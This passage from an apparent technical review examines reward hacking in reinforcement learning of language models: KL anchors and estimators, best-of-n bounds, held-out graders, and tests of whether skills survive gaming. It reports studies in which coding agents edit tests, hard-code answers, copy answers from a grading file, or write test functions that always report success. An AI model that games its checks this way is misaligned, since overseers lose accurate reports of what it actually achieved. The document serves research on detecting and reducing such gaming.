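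| n | KL(π ‖ π_ref), at most | KL(π_ref ‖ π), at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.6 nats |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 12.2 nats |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 58.8 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 992 nats |

Researchers long treated the first formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two equally likely answers, and one of them scores higher. At most, the best-of-n policy gives the better answer every time, so its KL never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

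The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among its n samples. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ = 1 in 100,000, that is less than 0.005 nats. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, but short ones may not.

The formula also fails when a test suite returns only pass or fail, because many different programs tie for the best score. If the experimenters choose at random among the programs that pass, the KL depends only on the pass rate. For a problem that the reference passes 20% of the time, best-of-16 passes 97% of the time. The two-outcome expression at the start of this section then gives 1.44 nats instead of the formula's 1.84, and it cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61, for any n.

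Best-of-n is a useful third arm alongside the anchored and early-stopped runs. It changes no parameters, so it cannot overwrite skills or make training unstable. With pass-or-fail rewards and random tie-breaking, it keeps the reference's mix of honest and exploiting answers among those that pass, as the exact anchored optimum does. Any departure from that mix in a trained policy must come from training. For graded rewards, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses Best-of-Poisson, a version that draws a random number of samples. Its KL is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the proxy reward it achieves.

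Two policies at the same KL can have been optimised by different amounts. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. Training can change a policy's wording in ways that add KL without affecting the proxy or gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimised. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score.

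A trained policy may game less than best-of-n at 2 nats of KL just because its 2 nats come from irrelevant changes. It is fairer to compare the share of rewarded responses that are gaming, prompt by prompt, or the gaming rate at equal proxy reward.

### Measurements that change the answer

A matched comparison is only as good as the KL values behind it, and there are several defensible ways to compute them.

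The direction of the KL matters because the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref) responds mainly to new behaviour, while the reverse, KL(π_ref ‖ π), responds mainly to dropped behaviour. Two runs that match on one may differ widely on the other, so both are worth reporting. The reverse KL is also convenient to measure, because one set of responses from the frozen reference can be used for every checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues approximated the reverse KL and saw much the same rise and fall in win rate.

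Whether two policies match can also depend on whether KL is measured per response or per token. A response's KL is the sum of contributions from its tokens, so a policy that writes longer responses will usually accumulate more. Suppose an unanchored policy has learned a short exploit and writes 300 tokens at 0.02 nats each, while an anchored one writes 600 tokens of legitimate code at 0.01 nats each. Both have moved 6 nats per response, but the unanchored policy has moved twice as far per token. The anchored objective and the limit on gaming above both use KL per response. Reporting the average response length as well would let readers convert to KL per token.

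The choice of prompts matters because a mean KL doesn't show which prompts the policy changed on. A mean of 2 nats could be 2 nats on every problem, or 4 nats on the half that the model cannot solve and 0 on the rest. If gaming occurs mainly on the hard problems, these two policies are a poor match. Grouping the prompts by the reference's pass rate would show the difference. KL on the training task is also a poor guide to changes on unrelated tasks, where some of the forgetting may occur.

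Measured KL also depends on the estimator. The simplest estimator is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities on the policy's own output. It is right on average but noisy, and individual estimates can be negative. A popular alternative, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds a term that averages zero and keeps every estimate from falling below zero.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares these with a new estimator, which computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response. The policy was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. With one response per prompt, the plain estimator gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, the new one gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and Schulman's gave 6.28 with a standard deviation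 of 2.54. A few responses to which the reference model assigned a much higher probability than the policy did distorted Schulman's estimates, especially on neutral and negative prompts.

The test put Schulman's estimator at a disadvantage because the researchers applied it to whole responses. Training code usually applies it to each token, where the probability ratios are less extreme. Still, an error of half a nat could matter. In the earlier example, gaming rose by 6 points per nat between the two checkpoints, so that error would shift the interpolated rate by 3 points and account for most of the 4-point difference.

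The KL estimator used during training raises a separate problem, because a penalty with a sound formula can still push the policy in the wrong direction or not at all. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) analyzed the gradients that result when training code subtracts the estimate from the reward, as InstructGPT's did, or puts it in the loss, as GRPO does. The plain estimator gives the correct gradient on average when it is part of the reward. In the loss, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty adds noise without holding the policy near the reference model.

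Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and confirmed that the choice of estimator and its placement in the reward or the loss matter. With the plain estimator in the loss, Qwen became unstable at two of the four penalty strengths and Llama at three. Training was stable with the plain estimator in the reward. Schulman's estimator led to collapse when it was in the reward. Training was stable with it in the loss, where GRPO uses it, but the gradient still differed from that of the intended penalty. They report that configurations with correct gradients produced models that did better on both the training task and other tasks.

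The same β can therefore penalise KL differently in different papers. Gao and colleagues added their penalty to the reward, while Ackermann and colleagues put theirs in the loss, which may partly explain why their plots disagree. Noise in the gradient can also shift the curve. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain gradient estimator and 18 with their own, over the same range of β. Of the models with the best combinations of reward and KL, 76% were trained with their estimator. The reward there was the one that training optimised, so the result doesn't measure gaming, but an experimenter could easily mistake a shift like this for an effect of the KL penalty.

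Learning rate needs the same care, since it could determine whether gaming rose or fell in Li and colleagues' multiplication task. Experimenters should use the same learning rate for the anchored and unanchored runs, or repeat the comparison at several learning rates.

### What equal distance leaves open

KL predicts forgetting as well as gaming. Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL as a sign that most of the reference's abilities survive. Matching on KL therefore removes a confound but doesn't identify the mechanism behind any remaining difference. If an anchored policy games less at 6 nats, anchoring may have suppressed the exploit directly, or it may have preserved more of the policy's honest skill and so reduced the need for the exploit.

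Gaming itself raises KL, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A policy that tampers with nearly every test has to be several nats from its reference, so matching at 3 nats selects an unanchored checkpoint from before the exploit took over and compares it with an anchored policy that may have trained for many more steps. Even if the two game equally, the anchor could have prevented a great deal of gaming by holding the policy at 3 nats. A comparison at equal steps includes that effect, and the matched comparison deliberately removes it, so the difference between their results estimates how much of the anchor's benefit comes from limiting KL alone.

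Running the matched comparison once with the exploit open and once with it closed helps test whether general skill loss explains the difference in gaming. Suppose that at 6 nats the anchored policy games less than the unanchored one when the exploit is open, and that the two solve equally many problems when it is closed. General skill loss would then be a poor explanation. The unanchored policy from the open-exploit run could still have lost skill because it gamed, and the only way to find out is to test that policy on problems it cannot cheat on.

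## Held-out true rewards and tests of whether the skill survives

A policy that has learned to game its reward may still be able to do the task. To find out, experimenters need a measure of true reward that the policy cannot game, and tests that show whether the policy has lost the skill or stopped using it.

Every held-out measure makes mistakes, and the damaging ones are those it shares with the proxy. Suppose the starting model writes 1,000 wrong programs, of which the proxy accepts 50 and the held-out grader accepts 20, an error rate of 2%. If the grader's 20 errors are spread at random among the wrong programs, only about one of them is among the proxy's 50. But if all 20 are among those 50, training will make such errors more common, because it rewards whatever the proxy accepts. Once the policy's wrong programs all resemble those 50, the held-out grader accepts 40% of them, so gaming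 the proxy looks like real improvement.

| Measure of true reward | What it can miss | When it shares the proxy's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Shortcuts that happen to pass every test | Both sets of tests have the same source |
| Exact answer check | Correct answers that the policy copied or guessed | Both use the same faulty answer key |
| Stronger reward model | Flaws that resemble quality | Both models learned from the same preference data |
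| Model judge | Exploits that involve files the judge does not see | The proxy is a similar judge |
| Human raters | Subtle faults, and anything outside the sample they read | The proxy learned from similar raters |

### What hidden tests and judges catch

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several of these measures on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) worked in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, recorded any edits to the test files, and asked language models to judge the final programs. A person then reviewed the submissions that any of these methods flagged.

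Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristics, programs that work on many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. The hidden tests also failed to identify seven other hacks. Four of those passed every test, and three failed even the visible ones, in some cases because the agent had hard-coded only a few of the answers.

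The best judges did better. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-5 caught every known hack and wrongly flagged one submission, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests add little to a good judge. But the evidence is thin, because the agents used to compare the judges, Codex and Claude Code, produced only four hacks on those problems. The reviewers also didn't read most of the unflagged submissions, so they could have missed hacks that no method flagged.

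Hidden tests are better at measuring true reward than at detecting gaming. On the clearly specified problems, the only hack that passed all the hidden tests came from Gemini, which had edited the test script but submitted a correct program. Heuristics are a bigger concern, because three of Claude Code's passed every visible and hidden test when the benchmark's tests covered the possible inputs poorly. These agents had not trained on the tests, and rewarding a policy for passing them would encourage such heuristics more.

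The judges in this experiment had a different weakness because they saw the problem and the final program but not the tests. Some of the benchmark's tests were wrong, and when an agent wrote a program to match a wrong test, GPT-5, acting as judge, took the program for an honest mistake.

Hidden tests and exact answer checks can't detect that an agent copied a correct answer. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, reports that agents could find solutions to all four of its agentic benchmarks in leaked Git history or through web search. The developers removed the leaked history, then checked their runs with a judge and manual review and found no significant reward hacking.

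*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) handles copying by scoring correctness and exploit use separately. A grader outside the agent's sandbox recomputes the right answer, and a set of rules searches the agent's command log for exploits. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain IDs from a large log file. It instead copied them from a grading file it found, so the run counted as both correct and an exploit.

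Thaman also checked the rules by hand on 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. With a sample of 50, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain exploits, which is a wide margin given that the models' measured exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

### A second reward model may share the first one's blind spots

In experiments with a gold reward model, the gold score is the true reward by definition. Ordinary training has no such model, and a second reward model trained on the same preferences may overrate the same responses. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) say such shared errors are why a defence based on disagreement between reward models worked poorly against exploits in their experiments.

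They also collected 500 genuine and 500 exploiting responses that their reward model had scored highly. Because they selected for high scores, the reward model's averages for the two groups were close, at 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, given only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34, so a different kind of grader could largely tell the two groups apart.

Their coding experiment reports both gaming and held-out accuracy, with and without a KL penalty. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the penalty lowered the gaming rate by about 13 percentage points, from 55–61% to 42–48%. It also lowered accuracy on held-out tests by 2.3 points in every model. The unpenalised policies were at least 5.5 points more accurate than the starting models, so there was no overall skill loss for the penalty to prevent. The simplest explanation is that the penalised policies learned less of everything,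 including the exploit.

This result is less certain because the paper's training curve and its table of final results are inconsistent for Llama-3.1-8B. The curve shows true coding performance falling below the starting model's, but the table puts it 5.5 points above. The two may use different measures or checkpoints.

Human raters can inspect reasoning and run code, but they are expensive, so experimenters mostly use them to audit a sample. Their errors are likely to correlate with those of a reward model trained on human preferences. If hurried raters prefer long, confident answers, the reward model will learn that preference, and other hurried raters will agree with its scores. An audit should therefore give raters more time and better tools than the original labellers had, and should hide which policy wrote each response.

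### A fall from 50% to 20%

Even a perfect measure of true reward doesn't explain why it fell. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between possessing a capability and exhibiting it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it respond well, provided the prompt doesn't itself supply the skill. A policy that games its reward may have stopped exhibiting a skill it still possesses.

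Suppose a coding agent solves 50% of a set of problems before reinforcement learning and 20% afterwards, according to a grader it cannot fool. The experimenters then make the test files read-only and rerun the agent without further training. When the agent tries to edit a test, it gets an error message and can try something else.

If the agent now solves 48%, most of the skill survived, and the agent had been gaming problems it could have solved. An anchor that only preserved the original skill could have added about two points. If an anchored agent had scored 45% with the exploit open, nearly all of its advantage would have come from gaming less.

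A score of 22% is harder to interpret, and the experimenters need to read the attempts. If the agent keeps trying to edit the tests until it runs out of time, the score is weak evidence about its skill. If it makes a serious attempt at nearly every problem and still solves only 22%, it has probably lost the skill. General forgetting could be the cause, or gaming could have displaced the skill. The unanchored run with the exploit closed during training would help distinguish these causes. If that policy also ends near 22%, training erodes the skill without any gaming. If it stays near 50%, gaming is the more likely cause.

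These readings need many problems. With 100 problems, a score of 48% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, and with 1,000 the margin is about 3. The experimenters should also check which problems the agent solves, because new skills can offset the loss of old ones in the average score.

Closing the exploit is informative only if the policy can tell that it has been closed. A model that writes a single response to an unchanged prompt will write the same responses whether or not the exploit still works. If a tamper-proof grader gives the model 20% before the exploit is closed, it will also give it 20% afterward, even if the model could solve half the problems.

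This complicates an otherwise useful result from *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026), another version of their test-rewriting study. They trained models with and without write access to the test function, then tested all of them without it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Model | Write access in training | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
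| Phi-4-mini | No | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |

With write access, Phi-4-mini lost more than nine tenths of its accuracy on LeetCode, the training task, but only 16% and 8% on the other two sets of programming problems. A model that had lost its general ability to program would have done much worse on those two sets. More likely, the model had learned a habit, specific to the LeetCode prompt, of writing a token solution and a test function that always reported success. In one late example, Llama's program compares two counts and then returns either −1 or 0, whatever the correct answer is.

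The models were never told about the write access during training, so if the test prompt was the same, they had no reason to change their behaviour when that access was removed. The 1.2% therefore measures how often Phi-4-mini still solved LeetCode problems by default, not how many it could solve. Wu and Tang also do not report the models' scores before training, so some of the gap could be skill that the gaming models never acquired.

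Thaman's agents could notice the difference, because they worked in several steps and explored their files. Hardening the environment lowered their exploit rate by 5.7 points, or 87.7%, without lowering task success. o3 extracted the IDs honestly once the grading file was gone. But those percentages imply that only about 6.5% of runs had used an exploit before hardening, so task success could have fallen by at most about 6.5 points, even if the agents in those runs couldn't do the work. The experiment also used finished models and did not measure what they had forgotten during training.

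### Asking, sampling and retraining

The easiest alternative is to ask for an honest solution. *Countdown-Code* provides two suitable instructions. The first is to leave the test file alone and use legitimate arithmetic, and the stricter second one adds a warning that any trick will invalidate the solution. A policy that complies and succeeds has the skill, but one that fails may just have ignored the instruction.

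Models often ignore instructions to use valid methods. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1% of final submissions as hacks. Adding a rule about valid methods to the prompt lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 8.3 points higher with the rule. Experimenters should also give the starting model the same instruction, because a more careful prompt might raise any model's score.

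Sampling many attempts per problem can reveal a skill that the policy seldom uses. If the policy solves a problem honestly in 2% of its responses, a single attempt will usually fail, but 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of including a solution. The starting model must get the same number of attempts, because a policy that solves 50% of problems in 100 attempts has lost skill if the starting model solves 80%.

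A policy that games the reward heavily needs more samples, because if it makes a serious attempt in only 5% of responses, it takes about 20 samples to get one. Each attempt should also start from a blank context, because Roth and colleagues found that models with a memory across games tended to hack again once they had done so. The method suits tasks where luck is unlikely to help. If the answer is a two-digit number, a policy could easily get it right at least once in a hundred samples by guessing.

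The remaining option is to retrain the policy briefly on a clean reward and see how quickly its true score returns. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this method on skills they knew the models had. They fine-tuned models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to restore the hidden performance without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the performance on coding and mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning also worked well on code, but it was less reliable when the visible behaviour was very poor. On mathematics, the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely answered correctly, so training had few correct answers to reinforce.

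A policy that games almost every problem has the same difficulty, so slow recovery under a clean reward doesn't prove that the skill is gone. Demonstrations are a better test. One worked example cannot teach a model to program, so a large gain from it is strong evidence that the skill survived. This evidence weakens with longer retraining because fine-tuning can reintroduce a capability as well as reveal it, as Greenblatt and colleagues note. Giving the same training examples to a model that never had the skill would show how much they teach. Password-locked skills may also be easier to recover than neglected ones, since the locked models were still trained to use them whenever the password appeared.

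### What persisted under a clean reward

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, took a policy that had learned to exploit its reward and retrained it on a clean one. They first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three planted exploits, such as returning an object that compares equal to anything. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%, while the hacking rate approached 65%.

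At about step 180, when the hacking rate was 40%, they copied the policy and continued training the copy on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, and the share of solutions that passed both sets of tests rose towards 49%. The capability that persisted throughout was exploiting the tests, not solving the problems.

The researchers tested whether the skill survived by showing the model a fixed set of hacked solutions. For each one, they asked whether it solved the problem, whether a limited grader would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two judge models scored the answers. The model did well on all three questions for about 73% of the solutions, and that share held steady while its own hacking nearly vanished. When the researchers brought back the exploitable tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164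 in the original run.

The comparison of 22 with 164 overstates the effect somewhat, because the retrained policy also had far more programming practice. A fairer control would train a policy on the clean reward for the same 260 steps and then expose it to the exploits for the first time. Still, the result is a warning that a low gaming rate under a KL penalty may last only as long as the penalty, because a policy can stop gaming and still know how to do it. Removing the penalty and measuring how quickly gaming returns would test this.

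It is less clear whether the programming skill had survived. The true score returned to about its earlier peak, but the policy had first reached that peak in about 100 steps, so 80 steps of clean training could have retaught much of what it had lost. Beigi and colleagues did not train the original model on the clean reward for comparison. A better hint comes from an experiment in which they removed the patterns of internal activity associated with judging correctness, predicting what the grader will accept, and finding exploits. Removing them lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, so the unaltered model must have been hacking in at least 26% of its responses. Yet the unaltered model scored 61% on coding tasks without an evaluator to exploit, and 59% after the removal. Those tasks may have been easier than the training problems, but a model that had forgotten how to program would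 not have scored 61%.

### Kept skill or a changed prompt?

Most of these tests change the policy's input, and the new wording could affect behavior more than removing the exploit does. In one *Countdown-Code* experiment, the training prompt included an extra sentence suggesting that the test would pass, and two models learned to hack in nearly every response. When the researchers removed the sentence at test time, hacking almost disappeared without any retraining. If they had also closed the exploit, they might have credited the whole recovery to closing it.

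For a multi-step agent, experimenters can separate the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of the exploit by changing the wording while the exploit stays open, and by closing the exploit while the wording stays the same. A correct program is evidence of skill under either condition, as long as the new wording contains no hints. But a skill that appears only under new wording will not help people who use the original prompt.

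The wording of the request can also bias a comparison between anchored and unanchored policies. An anchored policy stays closer to a reference policy that may follow instructions well, so asking for honest work could raise its score more even if both policies had kept the same skill. Experimenters would then mistake better instruction-following for better skill retention. Fine-tuning both policies on the same few demonstrations reduces this risk because it depends less on how each policy responds to a request.

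## Measuring skill loss when there is nothing to exploit

The simplest way to exclude reward gaming from a measurement is to choose a task whose reward has no known exploit. Any benefit from a KL penalty must then come from preserved skill or steadier optimisation. In the two-by-two design, such tasks fill only the closed column, so results on them estimate R + G − L but not S.

Any reward might have exploits, but training curves can help show whether an agent is using them. Gaming raises the proxy reward, while losing a needed skill usually lowers it. In the Minecraft and NetHack experiments below, the unanchored agents earned less of the reward they were trained to maximise, so gaming is an unlikely explanation.

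### Anchors to human play

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached expert human level at the real-time strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, was first trained to imitate people. According to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), the first dataset contained 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players. The agents then played each other in reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for deviating from the imitation model. The developers said the penalty was meant to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity", as quoted in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021).

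Preserving diverse strategies is close to retaining skills, because a strategy that loses to current opponents may beat later ones. Exploration is a separate benefit, because a KL penalty that helped the agent find good strategies would raise its win rate even if an agent trained without the penalty had forgotten nothing. Win rates alone therefore could not measure forgetting.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* explains that its KL loss was meant to keep the Minecraft agent from forgetting latent skills before it had gathered the materials to use them. Pretraining had included videos of people smelting iron in furnaces, for example, but the pretrained model never performed the whole sequence unprompted.

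The KL penalty could preserve a skill only if the reference model used it often enough. The agent that made diamond pickaxes started from a model with extra imitation training on early-game videos. A second agent, which started from the general pretrained model, learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never smelted an ingot, probably because that model was initially too unlikely to do so. Its reward ended near 13, compared with 25 for the first agent.

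The evidence for the anchor itself is one comparison, in which the agent without the KL loss stalled at crafting tables. That agent may have forgotten how to craft, or it may have lost other useful human habits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that human habits help when a reward is misleading in the short term. For example, people keep a crafting table they will need later, although carrying it earns nothing at the time. Giving the stalled agent the missing materials and checking whether it could still make a pickaxe would have helped to settle the question.

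### Skills that the agent needs later

Wołczyk and colleagues measured skill loss in Montezuma's Revenge. By the time their agent first got back to a later room, it had lost much of its skill there. They attribute such losses to the order in which an agent meets the parts of a task.

A toy problem shows how this happens. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to carry it home. It observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it moves right with probability σ(w·o + b), where σ converts any number into a probability. Suppose the agent has already learned the return trip, but only by making b negative. The negative b also makes it walk left on the way out. Training on the outward trip raises b, and by the time the agent reaches the apple, it no longer walks home. If it had instead learned the return trip through a negative w, it would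 already walk right on the way out, and little would need to change. Forgetting was worse when the apple was further away, because the agent reached the return trip less often early in training.

Their largest experiment used NetHack, a game set in a randomly generated dungeon. The starting policy had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based bot, from 115 billion game steps, and it scored about 5,200 points. Like many imitators, it had copied the bot imperfectly, and it rarely left the first dungeon level. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned it with three retention techniques:

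- **KL on the agent's own states** compares the policy with the frozen starting policy wherever the agent currently goes.
- **Imitation on expert states** makes the same comparison in situations from about 8,000 of AutoAscend's games.
- **A weight penalty** charges Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² for moving the network's parameters θ from their starting values θ*, with a larger Fᵢ for parameters that matter more to the old behaviour.

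The first two techniques use the reverse KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

| NetHack training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuning, no retention technique | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with a weight penalty | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with imitation on expert states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with KL on own states | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning erased about seven eighths of the starting score and left the agent slightly worse than one trained from scratch. The weight penalty prevented much of the loss but produced no net improvement. With a KL penalty computed on the agent's own states, the score doubled, a record for a neural network in this setting.

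Two training choices complicate the comparison in the table. The researchers switched off an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, in the runs that used a retention technique, and this may account for part of the gap. They also let the KL term on the agent's own states decay by half roughly every 35,000 training steps but kept the imitation term constant. A different schedule might have changed which of the two performed better.

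The in-game score is a proxy for skill, and Wołczyk and colleagues note that expert players can finish NetHack with a low score. But the agent with the highest score also went deepest into the dungeon, survived longest and collected the most gold, so there is little sign that it had found a way to score points without playing well.

A second test directly measured skills needed later in the game. The researchers let AutoAscend play until it reached a given level, saved the game, and had each agent continue from there. One of these levels was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that gives no reward at first but unlocks valuable equipment. Imitation on expert states preserved this skill through constant rehearsal. KL on the agent's own states had the best overall score but was less effective at preserving the Sokoban skill, because the agent never reached Sokoban early in fine-tuning and so the penalty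 never applied there.

### When the anchor has nothing to protect

In Montezuma's Revenge and a robot-arm task, a KL penalty on the agent's own states failed completely. The starting policies had mastered only the later stages, so in the early stages the penalty kept the agent close to a policy that had never learned them. Imitation on states from the later stages worked well because it left the agent free to learn the early ones.

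The robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a plug from a wall and push an object around a wall, and it could already do the last two stages. With imitation on those two stages, it completed the full sequence in 80% of attempts. Plain fine-tuning gave almost the same results as training from scratch.

Wołczyk and colleagues then varied how many unfamiliar stages came first. They measured how much faster the agent learned a known stage than an untrained network would, on a scale where 0 means no faster and 1 means perfect from the start. For the final stage, plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 with one unfamiliar stage and 0.00 with four, but the intervals overlap, so the decline is uncertain. Imitation scored at least 0.93 throughout.

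The most useful control put the two known stages first. In that order, plain fine-tuning matched the retention techniques and sometimes did slightly better. If the techniques had helped mainly by steadying optimisation, they should have helped in this order too. This is good evidence that their benefit in the original order came from retention (R) rather than general regularisation (G).

Language-model anchors resemble KL on the agent's own states, since training code computes the penalty on responses the policy has just written. When the training prompts are all programming problems, the penalty can protect translation only if staying close to the reference on those problems also limits changes elsewhere.

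### Distance on the new task predicts forgetting

There is evidence that it does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models, some by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and others by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. They then tested the language models' old abilities on six unrelated benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming, and the robot models' old abilities on opening and closing drawers.

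At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting across both methods. A quadratic function of this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

To compare rival predictors, the researchers needed many more runs than is practical with large models. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and then measured its accuracy on clothing. Across about 500 runs per method, the same KL predicted that accuracy with an R² of 0.96. KL in the usual anchor direction did nearly as well, at 0.93. Changes in the network's weights and internal activations did much worse, at 0.34 to 0.58.

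Shenfeld and colleagues also intervened on the KL. On the digit task, any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even image, so many answer distributions are perfectly accurate. The researchers calculated the one closest to the starting network and used it to label the training examples. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the distribution the model learns matters more than the training method.

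This is only indirect support for using a KL penalty to preserve skills, because the reinforcement learning runs on language models and robots had no such penalty. Scores on the old benchmarks also stayed almost unchanged in those runs, so a penalty could have prevented little loss. The fit combines two training methods that moved the models very different distances, so KL might predict less well among reinforcement learning runs alone.

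Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a similar pattern in larger models. They trained Mistral and four Qwen2.5 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K's maths problems with a wide range of settings. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL from the starting model grew, though they fell less in larger models. But when Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on chemistry, models of every size lost about as much of their old abilities for a given gain in the new one.

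In the experiments by Sabbaghi and colleagues, helpfulness nearly collapsed at a KL of around 0.3 nats per token, or 60 nats for a 200-token answer. Tampering with 93% of tests in the LeetCode environment required at least 6.3 nats per response. The actual figure may be higher, and the tasks differ, but an exploit could plausibly become dominant at a much lower KL than the one at which general abilities collapse. A KL limit loose enough to allow learning might therefore protect those abilities without preventing the exploit.

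The theory in *RL's Razor* has the same gap. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to its starting point among those that always earn the reward. If the grader accepts an exploit, that policy keeps the reference's mix of honest and exploiting answers, as the anchored optimum does.

### Forgetting on a fixed set of problems

A language model can also forget problems that remain in its training set. Shen and colleagues call this endogenous forgetting, because the model's own changes cause it. A model trained with GRPO learns from a problem only when some of its sampled answers succeed and others fail. As the model improves, the problems that meet this condition change, and so do the solutions that training reinforces. The model can then lose what it learned earlier while it learns from other problems.

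Average accuracy hides this, because gains on some problems offset losses on others. Let m(q, t) be the probability that the model solves problem q at checkpoint t, and let m*(q) be the highest value it reaches at any checkpoint up to the last one, T. Shen and colleagues define

Attained gain = E[ m*(q) − m(q, 0) ]

Unrecovered loss = E[ m*(q) − m(q, T) ]

where E averages over problems. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time at the start, 70% at its best and 50% at the end, the attained gain is 50 points and the unrecovered loss is 20. Subtracting the loss from the gain always gives the net change in accuracy, here 30 points.

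Each problem has its own best checkpoint, so an unrecovered loss of 20 points does not mean the model as a whole was ever 20 points more accurate. Sampling noise also inflates both measures, since the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. To correct for this, the researchers used half the sampled answers to pick the best checkpoint and the other half to measure its accuracy. This stricter method still showed substantial forgetting on mathematics problems from the training set, but little on the programming problems.

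One experiment tested whether the shifting curriculum causes the forgetting by training fresh copies of the starting model to imitate the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run. One copy saw the answers in their original order and another saw them shuffled, with everything else the same.

The original order produced more unrecovered loss than the shuffled order in all six combinations of model and task. The largest difference was for Llama-3.2-3B on programming, where the original order lost 12.4 points and ended at 53.2% accuracy, while the shuffled order lost 4.3 points and ended at 57.0%. The original order also brought higher attained gains in all six combinations and higher final accuracy in two of them. Both copies trained on the same examples, and neither had a reward to maximise during this training, so gaming cannot explain a difference that comes from the order of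 the examples.

### Replaying successes instead of anchoring

Shuffling requires answers the model has not yet written, so it cannot be done during live training, and replay is the practical substitute. Shen and colleagues stored successful answers during training and added a small supervised loss on a sample of them at each step. They favoured problems the model currently solved least often, and temporarily lowered a problem's priority after replaying it.

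The table shows five of the eight settings, with all values in percentage points. Cryptarithm is a puzzle in which letters stand for digits in a sum.

| Task and model | Unrecovered loss, standard / replay | Attained gain, standard / replay | Final accuracy, standard / replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 17.5 / 4.5 | 28.2 / 22.1 | 34.4 / 41.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 / 3.4 | 17.2 / 13.4 | 23.1 / 25.5 |
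| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.7 / 1.7 | 15.1 / 9.3 | 19.7 / 19.9 |
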